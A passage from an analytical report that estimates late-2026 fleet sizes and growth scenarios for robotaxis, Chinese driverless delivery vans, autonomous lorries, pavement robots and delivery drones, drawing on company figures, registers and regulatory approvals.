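Some of Apollo Go's kilometres may have been driven without passengers, since it was testing in London and Hong Kong. New services evidently do a lot of driving without customers. Pony.ai's Zagreb service had driven more than 200,000 kilometres by the end of October but completed only several thousand trips, or 20 kilometres or more per trip.

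The method also estimates the average number of cars operating between July and September. It leaves out idle cars and cars added later, including some of those in Dubai, where Baidu doubled its fleet. Counting them would make the total fleet larger than the estimate. A range of 1,200 to 2,500 cars allows for these omissions, with the upper half somewhat more likely than the lower.

### The world total

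Adding up the operators' fleets gives a range for early December 2026. The low figures use the latest count or the most cautious estimate. The high figures for Waymo and WeRide assume that each fleet kept growing at its recent pace after its last count. The high figure for Pony.ai assumes that its fleet kept growing after its last count at the pace needed to meet its target.

| Operator | Latest count | Date | Low | High |
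|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 able to drive driverless | September to November 2026 | 4,488 | 4,850 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 in its robotaxi fleet | 30 September 2026 | 2,768 | 3,300 |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 in its robotaxi fleet | 31 October 2026 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Apollo Go | None; estimated from distance | July to September 2026 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| Tesla | About 1,841 registered in Texas | Late November 2026 | 518 | 1,841 |
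| Zoox, Avride and others | Incomplete | Various | 300 | 1,500 |
| **Total** | | | **11,574** | **16,491** |

The midpoint is about 14,000, plus or minus roughly 2,500. The last row has the weakest evidence. Its low figure is based on the 317 vehicles Avride had on the Texas register in June 2026. Its high figure is a guess that allows for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as well as smaller Chinese and European fleets and Tesla's cars outside Texas.

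Apollo Go and Tesla account for more than half of the uncertainty. An up-to-date number from each would narrow the range to about 2,300 cars.

The total covers all cars in robotaxi fleets, including some with a safety operator on board. The number driving without a safety operator at any moment is smaller, since cars also spend time charging, being cleaned or waiting in depots. Chinese companies have about half of the total, but Waymo is still the largest single operator, with around a third.

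### Plans for 2027 and beyond

Waymo reportedly has the most ambitious short-term plan. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, the news site Semafor reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the plan, that Waymo wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo has not publicly committed to these internal goals.

The goal for 2026 looks out of reach, as Waymo would need another 3,512 cars by 31 December. Even if the figure of 4,488 dates from mid-September, Waymo would have to add about 1,000 cars a month, six times its best average so far. If the figure dates from late November, it would have to add more than 2,600 a month.

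The goal for 2027 is also ambitious, but it leaves more time to build up production. To grow from 4,488 cars to 20,000, Waymo would have to add about 1,000 to 1,200 a month, doubling its fleet every six to seven months. It last doubled that quickly in 2024, when it had fewer than 1,500 cars. If it continues to add about 140 a month, it will have roughly 6,500 at the end of 2027.

Waymo has taken steps that could speed up its growth. According to Stumpf, it raised $5 billion in debt in September to expand its service, Zeekr's Ojai vans had entered service in three cities, and Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for it. That many vehicles would remove one limit on growth, but Waymo would still need depots, chargers, remote assistance staff and permission to operate. California's freeway ban shows that a regulator can restrict a service that is already running.

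Pony.ai's target of 3,500 cars is more modest and looks achievable, since it requires about 240 cars a month. The company has also announced that more than 4,000 robotaxis for foreign markets are under negotiation. If all those deals went through, the fleet would reach about 7,500, but they may not become orders, and Pony.ai gave no delivery date.

A shortage of cash could slow the growth of the Chinese robotaxi specialists. WeRide had 4.66 billion yuan in cash and similar holdings at the end of September 2026, about 2.47 billion less than nine months earlier by 凤凰网's calculation. At that rate, its holdings would last about 17 months, although WeRide's finance chief expects them to last more than four years. Pony.ai is in a stronger position, with $1.15 billion and a free cash outflow of $78 million in the third quarter, enough for more than three years at that rate. Both companies can grow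 faster than their own finances would allow if partners keep buying the cars. 虎嗅 considers repeat orders from partners the main test of Pony.ai's growth, because a partner whose cars attract too few passengers has little reason to buy more.

In November 2026 Tesla announced an investment of €3 billion at its site near Berlin, including a new plant that could build up to one million Cybercabs a year, with production starting in 2029. One million cars is about 70 times the current world fleet of robotaxis. In Texas, Tesla intends to end production of its Cybertruck pickup by late summer 2027 and use the space for Cybercabs.

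New car plants usually take time to approach full capacity, though. Not every Cybercab would become a robotaxi, either. IT之家 reported that Tesla had begun inviting selected customers to buy one for personal use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software. These cars would count as robotaxis only if they also carried paying passengers for Tesla.

### What different growth rates imply for 2030 and 2035

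Recent growth gives some idea of the range for the 2030s. Waymo has been adding 100 to 140 cars a month and WeRide about 170, while Pony.ai needs to add about 240 a month to meet its target. Tesla's Cybercab registrations in Texas rose by 534 in November, an unusually busy month. These add up to about 1,000 cars a month. The projections below start from 14,000 cars in early December 2026 and ignore retirements.

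| Assumption | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators add 1,000 cars a month between them | 63,000 | 123,000 |
| The world fleet doubles every two years | 57,000 | 325,000 |
| The world fleet doubles every year | 235,000 | 7.5 million |

Doubling every two years is close to Waymo's recent pace. Doubling every year is slower than WeRide's growth in the three months to October, so it isn't an extreme assumption for the next year or two. It becomes much more demanding later, because in 2035 alone operators would have to add about 3.7 million robotaxis and find passengers for them.

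The range for 2030 is fairly narrow by comparison, from about 57,000 to 235,000. The most obvious way for the total to far exceed that range is mass production of the Cybercab. If the Berlin plant opened at the start of 2029 and ran at full capacity from the first day, it would build two million cars by the end of 2030 and seven million by the end of 2035. That is a theoretical maximum for one factory, and actual output in the first two years would almost certainly be much lower. But even a tenth of that maximum would be 200,000 cars by the end of 2030, nearly as many as the whole world fleet would have if it doubled every year.

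## Driverless delivery vans, trucks and pavement robots

China's driverless delivery vans outnumber the world's robotaxis by about four to one. The two largest makers, Neolix and Zelos, each reported more than 30,000 vans in autumn 2026, compared with about 14,000 robotaxis worldwide. There are far fewer driverless lorries, mining trucks and pavement robots, and the counts of them are less reliable.

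### What the vans are and how people supervise them

A typical van is a box on wheels with no cab or steering wheel, about half the size of an ordinary car, according to Hunan Today's *Unmanned vehicle delivery expands across China*. The Neolix vans in Qingdao carry up to a tonne and six cubic metres of cargo. China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026) gives their top speed as 45 kilometres an hour and their range as 200 kilometres. Most take parcels from a depot to a local courier station, where people unload them. Some newer models are lorries. The carmaker Dongfeng sells a range with Zelos's driving system that goes up to 60 cubic metres and 13.6 tonnes.

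People supervise the vans remotely. The delivery company Meituan runs about 200 in Shenzhen, and its remote staff watch them live. If a van has an accident or gets stuck, they can switch it to manual control and drive it away (陈, *从配送十几箱水果到三四条轮胎 无人配送车驶入深圳街头日常*, 2026). Neolix runs a 24-hour remote centre and promises to get someone to a van in trouble within 15 minutes (中华网, *无人配送车行业出现首个公司级安全委员会*, 2026). Police officers who find a van blocking the road have to phone the operator and ask it to take over remotely or send a tow truck.

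None of these accounts gives the number of vans per remote worker, but the ratio can be roughly estimated from prices. A van rents for 2,000 to 2,500 yuan a month, while a driver in the city of Nantong costs at least 5,000 to 6,000, according to an executive at the van maker SAIC Maxus quoted in 第一财经's *比司机便宜一半，无人物流车还是不赚钱* (2026). If a remote worker costs 5,500 yuan a month, supervision for a single daily shift would cost about 1,800 yuan per van with three vans per worker, which is most of the rent, and 275 yuan with 20. Unless makers are subsidising supervision heavily, each worker therefore probably supervises ten or more vans. At 20 vans per worker, a fleet of 30,000 would need 1,500 people on duty when every van was running.

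Zelos is trying to automate part of this work. *建成首个L4万卡集群，九识宣布“城市级物理AI”战略升级* (杨, 2026) describes an AI "safety officer" that helps vans moving at less than 5 kilometres an hour. It can plan a detour, choose a new route or make the van pull over. If it works well, the number of vans per worker could rise a lot without any change to the vans.

### How many vans there are

Two industry bodies count China's driverless delivery vans, and their figures differ slightly. The China Communications and Transportation Association counted about 10,000 vans in 2024, 35,000 at the end of 2025 and 47,000 at the end of March 2026. The China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing counted nearly 40,000 at the end of 2025. Its survey for the first half of 2026 found more than 55,000, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to 中金在线's *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026).

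Company figures are more recent. Neolix said in October 2026 that it had more than 30,000 vans operating in over 20 countries and regions (Browning 2026, *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*). In August it had 27,000. A September article on 虎嗅 gave Neolix 17,000, but that number excludes vans abroad and matches the association's figure for March, so it was probably out of date.

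Zelos often quotes a total of more than 40,000 machines. *九识与易咖智车再签万台合作 九识大脑赋能超4万台车* (袁, 2026) reports a company vice-president's breakdown of this figure into about 30,000 of Zelos's own delivery vans and just over 10,000 machines that other manufacturers built around its driving system. The second group includes Dongfeng's vans, street sweepers, airport vehicles, security patrol vehicles and machines for farms and underground mines. The total counts cumulative installations, so it may include some machines that no longer work.

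The two companies' own vans total at least 60,000. Other makers had about 5,000 in March, and some of Zelos's 10,000 partner machines are also delivery vans. A reasonable range for autumn 2026 is 60,000 to 75,000 vans. The low end is 3.6 times the high estimate for robotaxis.

Zelos can change the behaviour of its partners' machines as well as its own. According to *九识联手易咖智车造无人车！首批2000台启动交付，再签万台协议* (Janson, 2026), vans of different brands can join one Zelos fleet management platform, and the company improves their driving system through software upgrades. Customers, local operators or manufacturers may own the vans, but for the purposes of remote control Zelos is still the operator. Its 40,000 machines are more than twice the number of robotaxis run by all companies combined.

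The vans drive little for the size of their fleets. Neolix reported a cumulative distance of more than 200 million kilometres in July, 220 million on 20 August and more than 260 million in late October, which works out to roughly 600,000 kilometres a day. (In August its founder put the daily distance at more than a million, which is hard to reconcile with those totals.) Zelos's total rose from 270 million kilometres in mid-September to over 300 million in mid-November, or by about 500,000 a day. Together the two fleets cover 1.1 million kilometres a day with some 60,000 vans, about 18 kilometres each. Baidu's Apollo Go covers a third of that combined distance with at most 2,500 robotaxis.

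Short rounds explain part of the difference, since a van may only shuttle between a depot and a few courier stations. But some vans are probably idle. Shenzhen had 1,300 registered driverless work vehicles at the end of June, and the local industry association reported just over 200,000 kilometres of driving in July, or 5 kilometres per vehicle per day. Either the reported distance leaves out some companies or many registered vehicles are rarely driven.

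### Orders and forecasts

Forecasts for 2030 range from about one million vans in China to more than 3.5 million. Some are for annual sales and others for fleet size, so they are easy to confuse.

| Forecaster | For 2026 | For 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Soochow Securities | Fleet above 100,000 | – |
| Caitong Securities | Sales above 100,000 | Sales above 550,000 |
| Zhang Tao, Tsinghua University | – | Demand of 1 million vans |
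| China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing | – | Sales of 860,000, fleet above 2 million |
| Forecast carried by Internet Info Agency | Sales of 89,000 | Sales near 1.5 million, fleet above 3.5 million |

The stock equation casts some doubt on the two largest fleet forecasts. 田 (2026), in *奇瑞长安东风集体入局，无人配送是「真风口」还是「新泡沫」？*, gives the federation's starting point as about 27,000 vans sold in 2025. To reach 860,000 in 2030, sales would have to double every year. Five years of such sales plus the existing fleet would total 1.7 million vans if none were scrapped. A fleet of more than two million would need even faster growth in the early years. The forecast Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in May has the same problem. Steady growth from 89,000 sales to 1.5 million adds up to about 2.9 million vans, well short of the forecast 3.5 million.

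Early growth has been slower than that. By the federation's figures, the fleet grew by roughly 12,000 in the second half of 2025 and 15,000 in the first half of 2026. The company counts suggest it has grown by about 2,500 a month since then. At that pace, a fleet of 70,000 in December 2026 would reach about 190,000 by the end of 2030. If it instead doubled every year, as it nearly did in the year to mid-2026, it would reach about 1.1 million, close to Zhang's figure. Soochow's forecast of 100,000 by the end of 2026, reported in *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge* (2026), looks too high.

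Neolix's own targets look even less realistic. Internet Info Agency reported in August that the company expected more than 50,000 vans by the end of "2024" and 150,000 by "2025", presumably misprints for 2026 and 2027. From late October, Neolix would have needed over 9,000 new vans a month to reach the first target, about seven times its pace since August. It could in principle afford the second. Neolix says a van now costs it less than $10,000, so the 120,000 more it would need would cost less than $1.2 billion. It raised nearly $400 million in October, though Sia (2026) reported in *Neolix Raises Nearly $400 Million to Accelerate Global Expansion and Commercial Deployment* that the money is for its operations network, service hubs abroad and AI training.

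Announced orders are also smaller than the headlines imply. In November Zelos signed an agreement with the vehicle maker 易咖智车 for 10,000 driving systems, but 袁 describes it as a plan for future cooperation, and the first batch is 2,000 vans. In June Dongfeng announced more than 4,000 orders, which 第一财经 calls orders of intent. China Post's order for 7,000 vans, about half of them under Zelos's management, is a firmer sign of demand. Jiemian's *China Post orders record 7,000 driverless vans, Zelostech takes lead* put the capacity of Zelos's six factories at 45,000 vehicles a year. China would need about 19 times that capacity to build 860,000 vehicles in a year.

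Driverless van fleets have plenty of room to grow if the vans make money. They handle only about 0.7 percent of parcel deliveries, more than 200 Chinese cities have opened roads to them, and national traffic rules took effect in July 2026. But competition has pushed some rental bids below 2,000 yuan a month, which 第一财经 says is below the break-even point. Cheng reported in *Zelos achieves RMB 10 billion valuation after new fundraise* that Zelos expected to break even at 50,000 vehicles. A chief operating officer at 易咖智车 told 田 that nearly all the established carmakers the company had dealt with stopped after delivering a few dozen vans.

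### Lorries on public roads

Far fewer lorries drive on public roads with nobody in the cab. Many companies call a lorry "autonomous" while a safety driver still sits behind the wheel, so a fleet total means little unless it counts lorries with and without a safety driver separately. Lorries can also move quickly between the two groups. The American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the request of the lorry's manufacturer.

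Its rival Kodiak had not started driverless runs on highways by 1 December 2026. It was preparing a service for IKEA on Interstate 45 in Texas and rated its readiness at 99 percent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* noted that Kodiak would not start driverless highway runs until it had completed its safety case, the documented argument that its lorries are safe enough.

In China, Pony.ai earned slightly more from lorries than from robotaxis in the third quarter of 2026, $18.0 million against $17.8 million, but its published results do not include a lorry count. Its fourth-generation lorries had entered mass production, and it was deploying lorries in Jiangmen and at Mawan in Shenzhen ahead of regular commercial service. A separate light truck designed to run with nobody on board was also in production, and the first ones were going to logistics customers in China's largest cities. That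 truck would compete directly with the bigger delivery vans, and future counts could easily include it in either group.

The number of lorries worldwide that run with nobody in the cab is probably in the hundreds at most, but this is a rough judgement. That number could grow quickly once a few companies have permission and a working design, because lorry makers can fit driving systems on existing production lines.

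### Mining trucks and pavement robots

Driverless mining trucks are older than any of these fleets. Komatsu and Caterpillar have supplied them to large open-pit mines for well over a decade, and Chinese mines have adopted them rapidly in recent years. They carry ore or waste rock along private roads, while staff in a control room, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away, assign routes and deal with stoppages. There were probably several thousand worldwide by the mid-2020s. They do not meet the definition of driverless used for road vehicles, because they stay on closed sites. Their growth is limited by the number of mines large enough to need them.

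Pavement robots are much smaller wheeled boxes that bring meals and groceries to customers at about walking pace. A remote worker can help when one cannot cross a road or get around an obstacle. Starship, one of the oldest companies in the business, had more than 2,700 robots around the end of 2025. The American companies Serve and Coco have fleets broadly similar in size, so the total is probably several thousand. Even if the total were 10,000, Neolix alone would have three times as many vans, each able to carry a tonne.

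| Group | Count | Date | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vans in China | More than 55,000 | Mid-2026 | Installed base, from an industry survey |
| Neolix vans, all countries | More than 30,000 | October 2026 | In operation, by the company's count |
| Zelos's own vans | More than 30,000 | November 2026 | Company total |
| Partner machines with Zelos's system | More than 10,000 | November 2026 | Cumulative installations, not all delivery vans |
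| All delivery vans | 60,000 to 75,000 | Autumn 2026 | Estimate from company totals |
| Lorries with nobody in the cab | Hundreds at most | Late 2026 | Rough judgement |
| Mining trucks | Several thousand | Mid-2020s | Rough judgement, closed sites only |
| Starship pavement robots | More than 2,700 | Around the end of 2025 | Company fleet |

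## Delivery drones and other civilian drones

Delivery companies probably had between 800 and 4,000 drones in service worldwide in late 2026, compared with 60,000 to 75,000 driverless delivery vans. A delivery company runs its drones from a control centre and can change how all of them behave at once. Private owners, farms and firms have several million drones, but a typical private drone is stored switched off and flies only when its owner charges it, takes it outside and uses the controller.

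### How delivery companies control their drones

Zipline, an American company that began by flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, describes itself as the largest drone delivery service. Its newer aircraft weighs 25 kilograms empty and carries up to 3.6 kilograms. It hovers at about 90 metres while a small pod takes the package down on a line. Amazon's MK30 weighs 35 kilograms empty and carries 2.3 kilograms. Wing, owned by Alphabet, uses much lighter aircraft.

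Zipline's staff monitor every flight but don't steer. The company said in written answers reproduced in DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026) that none of its flights has a live video feed or joystick piloting. Zipline can also update its aircraft's software over the air. In September 2026, its co-founder Ryan Oksenhorn described an update that shortened the median delivery flight by 48 seconds without changing the hardware. These drones are therefore controlled much more like robotaxis than like a hobbyist's drone.

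### Estimating the delivery fleets

None of the big companies publishes an up-to-date count of its aircraft. DroneXL asked Zipline in September how many it had in US service and got no figure. The number of deliveries gives an indirect estimate:

*aircraft = deliveries per day ÷ deliveries per aircraft per day*

Zipline says in its fact sheet that it makes a delivery every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day. The number of deliveries per aircraft has to come from plans and individual services. Wing wants to open up to 75 sites in Houston, each with up to 24 aircraft and at most 400 deliveries a day, according to AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston*. That is about 17 deliveries per aircraft per day at full capacity. Zipline uses four aircraft for about 20 prescription deliveries a week at a clinic in Ohio, which is less than one per aircraft per day.

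Dallas is probably more typical. Zipline made more than a million deliveries in the area between January and early November 2026, or about 3,200 a day, according to *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (Dina, 2026). Zipline and Walmart together run 21 sites in Texas and Arkansas, and each Dallas site may have up to 20 docks. If about 20 sites, each with 20 docks and one aircraft per dock, handled all the Dallas deliveries, each aircraft made about eight a day.

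Zipline would need about 340 aircraft worldwide if each averaged 17 deliveries a day, about 720 at eight deliveries, and about 1,150 at five. The estimate of 340 is unlikely, because Zipline's older long-range aircraft can make round trips of more than 190 kilometres, which take about two hours each. All three estimates exclude spares.

Zipline's published delivery totals are not quite consistent. The company passed two million deliveries in January 2026 and reported more than 2.5 million in early September. To pass a million in the Dallas area alone by 5 November, it would have needed roughly half a million deliveries in the previous two months, or about 8,000 a day. The September total was probably out of date when Zipline reported it.

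Wing says only that it makes thousands of deliveries a day. Walmart, which uses both companies, made more than 400,000 drone deliveries in the 89 days to 30 April 2026, or about 4,500 a day. Wing's total is therefore probably 2,000 to 5,000 a day. If each aircraft makes five to 17 deliveries a day, Wing would need 120 to 1,000 aircraft.

Amazon's fleet is harder to estimate because there is no recent delivery figure. DroneXL (2026) counted 40 Amazon hubs in September, using official filings and company statements. The Drone Girl's *New details emerge on planned Arizona Amazon drone delivery service* describes an older plan for about 470 flights a day at the hub in College Station, Texas, which would require 28 aircraft at Wing's rate of flights per aircraft. Most of the 40 hubs are new and presumably have far fewer flights. If each hub has five to 20 aircraft, the fleet totals 200 to 800.

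The latest firm figures for Meituan are from 2025. The company reported a cumulative total of about 450,000 drone deliveries by the end of 2024 and about 600,000 by mid-2025. That is around 800 a day in the first half of 2025, which 50 to 170 aircraft could handle. Manna, an Irish company, had made more than 200,000 deliveries by spring 2025, and its fleet was probably in the tens. Both companies have had more than a year to grow since then, and other Chinese companies also deliver parcels by drone.

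| Company | Deliveries a day | Basis | Estimated aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | 5,760 | Company fact sheet, 2026 | 340 to 1,150 |
| Wing | 2,000 to 5,000 | Inferred from company statements, 2026 | 120 to 1,000 |
| Amazon | Not published | 40 hubs, September 2026 | 200 to 800 |
| Meituan, Manna and others | Incomplete | Company totals from 2025, and a guess | 100 to 1,000 |
| **Total** | | | **About 800 to 4,000** |

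### Expansion plans

The companies' plans are many times larger than their fleets. Walmart has agreed to add 300 Zipline sites, which could hold 6,000 aircraft if each had 20. Wing expects to serve more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026). DroneXL's September count included 368 Wing sites, enough for about 8,800 aircraft at 24 each. Many of those sites probably don't exist yet, because the approvals behind the count set a maximum for each metropolitan area. Amazon aims to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026. One hub can serve a dozen towns, so about 40 hubs could be enough.

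Zipline has proposed making up to 130,000 drone deliveries a day in Phoenix and Tucson, more than 20 times its current worldwide rate (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). Uber has the most ambitious target, a million drone deliveries a day with Zipline by the end of 2029.

The consultancy PwC is more cautious. It expects drones worldwide to deliver $4 billion of consumer goods in 2029 and $65 billion in 2034, with an average order of $81 in 2034. At $81 an order, that is about 135,000 deliveries a day in 2029 and 2.2 million in 2034. Uber's target for 2029 is about seven times what PwC's forecast implies for all companies that year.

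| Plan or forecast | Deliveries a day | Aircraft needed at 17 deliveries each | Aircraft needed at 8 deliveries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline in Phoenix and Tucson (maximum) | 130,000 | 7,600 | 16,000 |
| PwC, world, 2029 | 135,000 | 8,000 | 17,000 |
| Uber with Zipline, end of 2029 | 1 million | 59,000 | 125,000 |
| PwC, world, 2034 | 2.2 million | 129,000 | 275,000 |

Zipline can build up to 20,000 aircraft a year at its factory near San Francisco, so building enough for Uber's target would take three to six years at full production. Demand would also have to grow much faster than it has. Zipline's first million deliveries took 2,684 days and its second took 699, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Wants 500 Drone Cities. Washington Cleared the Runway*. The second million averaged about 1,430 a day, and the rate has since quadrupled, so it seems to be doubling about every ten months. At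 that pace, Zipline would make around 70,000 deliveries a day at the end of 2029. To reach a million a day by then, deliveries would have to double every five months for three years.

### Rules on flying beyond the pilot's sight

US rules for small commercial drones ordinarily require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, which in practice means within a few hundred metres. A delivery drone that serves customers up to 16 kilometres away therefore needs special permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies delivery companies as small airlines and then approves their operations area by area, usually after an environmental review.

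These approvals have directly limited the number of flights. According to an FAA environmental review (2026), Zipline's site in Pea Ridge, Arkansas, started in 2022 with an assessment for up to 20 delivery flights a day, in daylight only. The limit rose to 100 in November 2023 and to 400, around the clock, in March 2026. In Dallas, Zipline is allowed 400 flights a day from each of up to 75 sites, or 30,000 in total. It was flying about a tenth of that in 2026, so demand and the number of open sites now seem to restrict flights there more than the legal limit does.

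Approvals have also become faster. The FAA says a site-specific review takes six to eight months, but DroneXL counted 34 approvals of Amazon hubs between February and June 2026, 22 of them on one day. The FAA's *Draft Programmatic Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2025) was meant to address the main environmental questions once for the whole country. It covers up to 1,150 deliveries a day per hub (DroneLife, 2025), and the agency signed the final version in July 2026. But progress is uneven. Zipline's plan for Seattle was still under review in November 2026, a year after public comments closed.

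A proposed rule called Part 108 would go further and make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the rule was still not final on 3 December, and the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July. One disputed provision would sometimes require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on this provision in January, and a later report by the congressional watchdog found gaps in the agency's plans for avoiding collisions.

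Besides deliveries, Part 108 could transform uses such as emergency response and infrastructure inspection, according to Badgi's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026). At the end of 2025 the United States had about 1.16 certified remote pilots for every registered commercial drone. If companies no longer need a pilot near each aircraft, a few people could supervise a large fleet, and drones that firms now fly by hand could become centrally controlled. This would take time even after the rule is final, which industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* regard as only a starting point for commercial scale.

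The European Union also requires permission, usually from a national authority, for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. Companies with a special certificate can approve some of their own operations, which makes it easier to open new sites.

### Registered drones in the United States, China and Europe

National registers count different things, so their totals are not comparable. The best-documented figures are in the FAA's *Compendium to FAA Aerospace Forecast 2026-2046*.

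| Register | What it counts | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, commercial | Individual drones from 250 grams to 25 kilograms | 424,516 | End of 2025 |
| US, hobby | Owners, however many drones they have | About 323,000 | 2025 |
| US, large drones | Individual drones over 25 kilograms | 8,637 | End of 2025 |
| China | Individual drones | About 2.2 million | End of 2024 |
| European Union | Owners and companies | Probably more than a million | Mid-2020s, rough judgement |

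China's total comes from its civil aviation authority. It rose steeply in 2024, when new national regulations began requiring owners of even the smallest drones to register. Some of the increase is therefore due to wider coverage rather than new drones. In Europe, an owner registers once and puts the same number on every drone, so the registers don't show how many drones there are.

Farm drones are a small part of these totals but do much heavier work, spraying crops or spreading seed and fertiliser. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of them, estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. China's agriculture ministry put the country's fleet, counting all makers, at about 250,000 that year. The US register had about 4,300 large drones at the end of 2024, most of them for spraying, and added 592 new sprayers in 2025, which suggests a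 far smaller US fleet of roughly 2,500 to 5,000.

DJI also dominates the market for camera drones. Market researchers commonly put its share of world consumer sales at 70 percent or more, but the company publishes no sales figures to confirm this. The FAA estimates that Chinese makers together control about 90 percent of the global commercial drone market. Their share of the drones still in use may differ.

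### Why registers both undercount and overcount

Registers miss many drones. In the United States, hobbyists do not have to register drones under 250 grams, and the FAA estimates that there were about 885,000 of these in 2025. Registers also miss drones whose owners ignore the rules. Hobbyists have to list a drone individually only if it has built-in Remote ID, a system that broadcasts its identity and position. In 2025 they had listed an average of 1.26 aircraft each, but reported 4.9 when the FAA surveyed them.

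Registers also include many drones that no longer fly. A US commercial registration lasts three years, and few owners are likely to cancel it after a crash. The FAA's survey suggests that the average drone lasts about three years, but many last only weeks or months. In 2025, about 8 percent of commercial registrants in the United States and 41 percent of those with foreign addresses made no flights. Another 27 percent of the US registrants flew only for fun, so the commercial register includes many hobby drones.

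The gap between registrations and imports is another reason for caution. Owners made about 126,000 new commercial registrations in 2025, but the United States imported only about 42,000 drones in that weight class. American production and old stock could explain some of the gap. Owners may also have re-registered old drones after their first registration expired.

To get around these problems, the FAA estimates the hobby fleet by multiplying the number of registrants by the number of drones each one flies. It gives a total of 1.59 million for 2025 in its text and 1.55 million in its forecast table. However, its description of the calculation leads to a much lower result. It multiplies 296,277 registrants by 2.8 drones each and another 26,802 by 5.0:

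*(296,277 × 2.8) + (26,802 × 5.0) = about 964,000*

The published total fits an average of nearly five drones per registrant, which is the survey's average before the FAA removes drones outside the weight limits. The FAA may have used the wrong average in either the description or the calculation. The US hobby fleet is therefore best treated as between 1 million and 1.6 million drones, excluding the smallest ones.

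### What makers can change remotely

Most private drones have no mobile data link of their own. The owner flies the drone by radio with a handheld controller, often using a phone or tablet as the screen. New software from the maker usually reaches the drone through the phone or a computer, after the owner has switched on the devices and agreed to install it. Many cheap toys cannot be updated at all. The FAA cites retail reports suggesting that toys and entry-level models make up 60 to 70 percent of drones under 250 grams.

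Makers can still loosen or tighten the limits on drones they have already sold, although each drone has to receive the new software or map data first. For years DJI's software blocked flights near airports and other sensitive sites unless the owner obtained permission. In January 2025 the company replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

Remote ID lets people nearby, including the police, see which drone is flying and where, but it can't be used to send the drone instructions.

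The main exceptions are drones kept in a weatherproof charging dock. Police forces, utilities and security firms can launch these over a network from another city, with nobody at the site. More of them would fly this way under Part 108. No official register lists them separately from ordinary commercial drones, so their number is unknown.

Even drones with the right software spend very little time in the air. In the FAA's survey, hobbyists with one or two registered aircraft made an average of 45 flights in 2025, each lasting about 17 minutes. That is less than 13 hours a year, spread over 3.6 drones, or about three and a half hours per drone. The survey averages imply about 4.3 million flying hours a year for all US hobby registrants. That works out to an average of roughly 500 hobby drones in the air at any moment, though there must be many more on a sunny weekend.

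A typical camera drone flies for 20 to 45 minutes before someone must swap or recharge its battery. Delivery drones return to their docks and recharge on their own. A delivery drone that makes eight 15-minute flights a day spends about 730 hours a year in the air, around 200 times as long as the average hobby drone. On average, about 80 of a thousand such delivery drones would be in the air at once. Measured by flight time, the delivery fleet is much closer in size to the hobby fleet than it is by number of drones.

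### Official forecasts to 2030 and beyond

The FAA's detailed drone forecasts run to 2030. For hobby and commercial drones, it gives low, base and high cases.

| US fleet | 2025 | 2030, low | 2030, base | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby, 250 grams to 25 kilograms | 1.55 million | 0.43 million | 1.62 million | 2.04 million |
| Commercial, same weights | 424,516 | 470,039 | 540,845 | 1,491,153 |
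| Under 250 grams | 885,000 | – | About 600,000 | – |
| Over 25 kilograms | 8,637 | – | 55,509 | – |

The range for hobby drones is wide mostly because it is uncertain how many exist today. The 2025 figure was 0.41 million in the low case and 1.93 million in the high case. Similarly, the high case for commercial drones counts every new registration ever made, without subtracting drones that have crashed or worn out.

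The FAA's base-case forecasts add up to about 2.87 million US drones in 2025 and 2.82 million in 2030, almost no change. The FAA expects the commercial fleet to grow by 5 percent a year and the number of very small drones to fall. In 2018 it expected 451,800 commercial drones by 2022, according to Airport Technology, but fewer than that were registered even at the end of 2025.

The forecast for the smallest drones could still be too high. The FAA assumes that about a third of them go out of use each year, so keeping the fleet at 600,000 would require about 200,000 imports a year. The United States imported only 9,500 in 2025. The FAA considers this collapse temporary, but if imports stayed at that level, the fleet would fall below 300,000 by 2028 and to about 145,000 by 2030.

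Large drones are the one group with rapid growth, at 46 percent a year. To reach 55,509, the fleet would have to grow by an average of more than 9,000 a year, about twice its 2025 growth, even though the FAA expects new registrations to slow over the next couple of years. Delivery companies could supply the extra growth. Zipline's newer aircraft and Amazon's MK30 both weigh more than 25 kilograms loaded, so they presumably belong in this group. They may already explain part of the jump in new registrations of large drones not used for spraying, from 1,368 in 2024 to 4,161 in 2025.

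Uber's target alone would require at least 59,000 aircraft by the end of 2029, more than the FAA expects for all large US drones a year later, although some of them might fly outside the US. The FAA leaves proposed rules out of its forecasts until they become final, so its figures do not include any growth from Part 108. If the rule takes effect in roughly its proposed form, the forecast for large drones could be too low.

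In China's best-known official projections, the civil aviation authority expected the "low-altitude economy" to be worth 1.5 trillion yuan in 2025 and 3.5 trillion in 2035. This category includes helicopters, passenger-carrying electric aircraft and supporting services as well as drones, so the projections can't be reliably converted into a number of machines. They imply growth of about 9 percent a year, much slower than the recent growth of China's drone register.

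## Warehouse, factory and household robots

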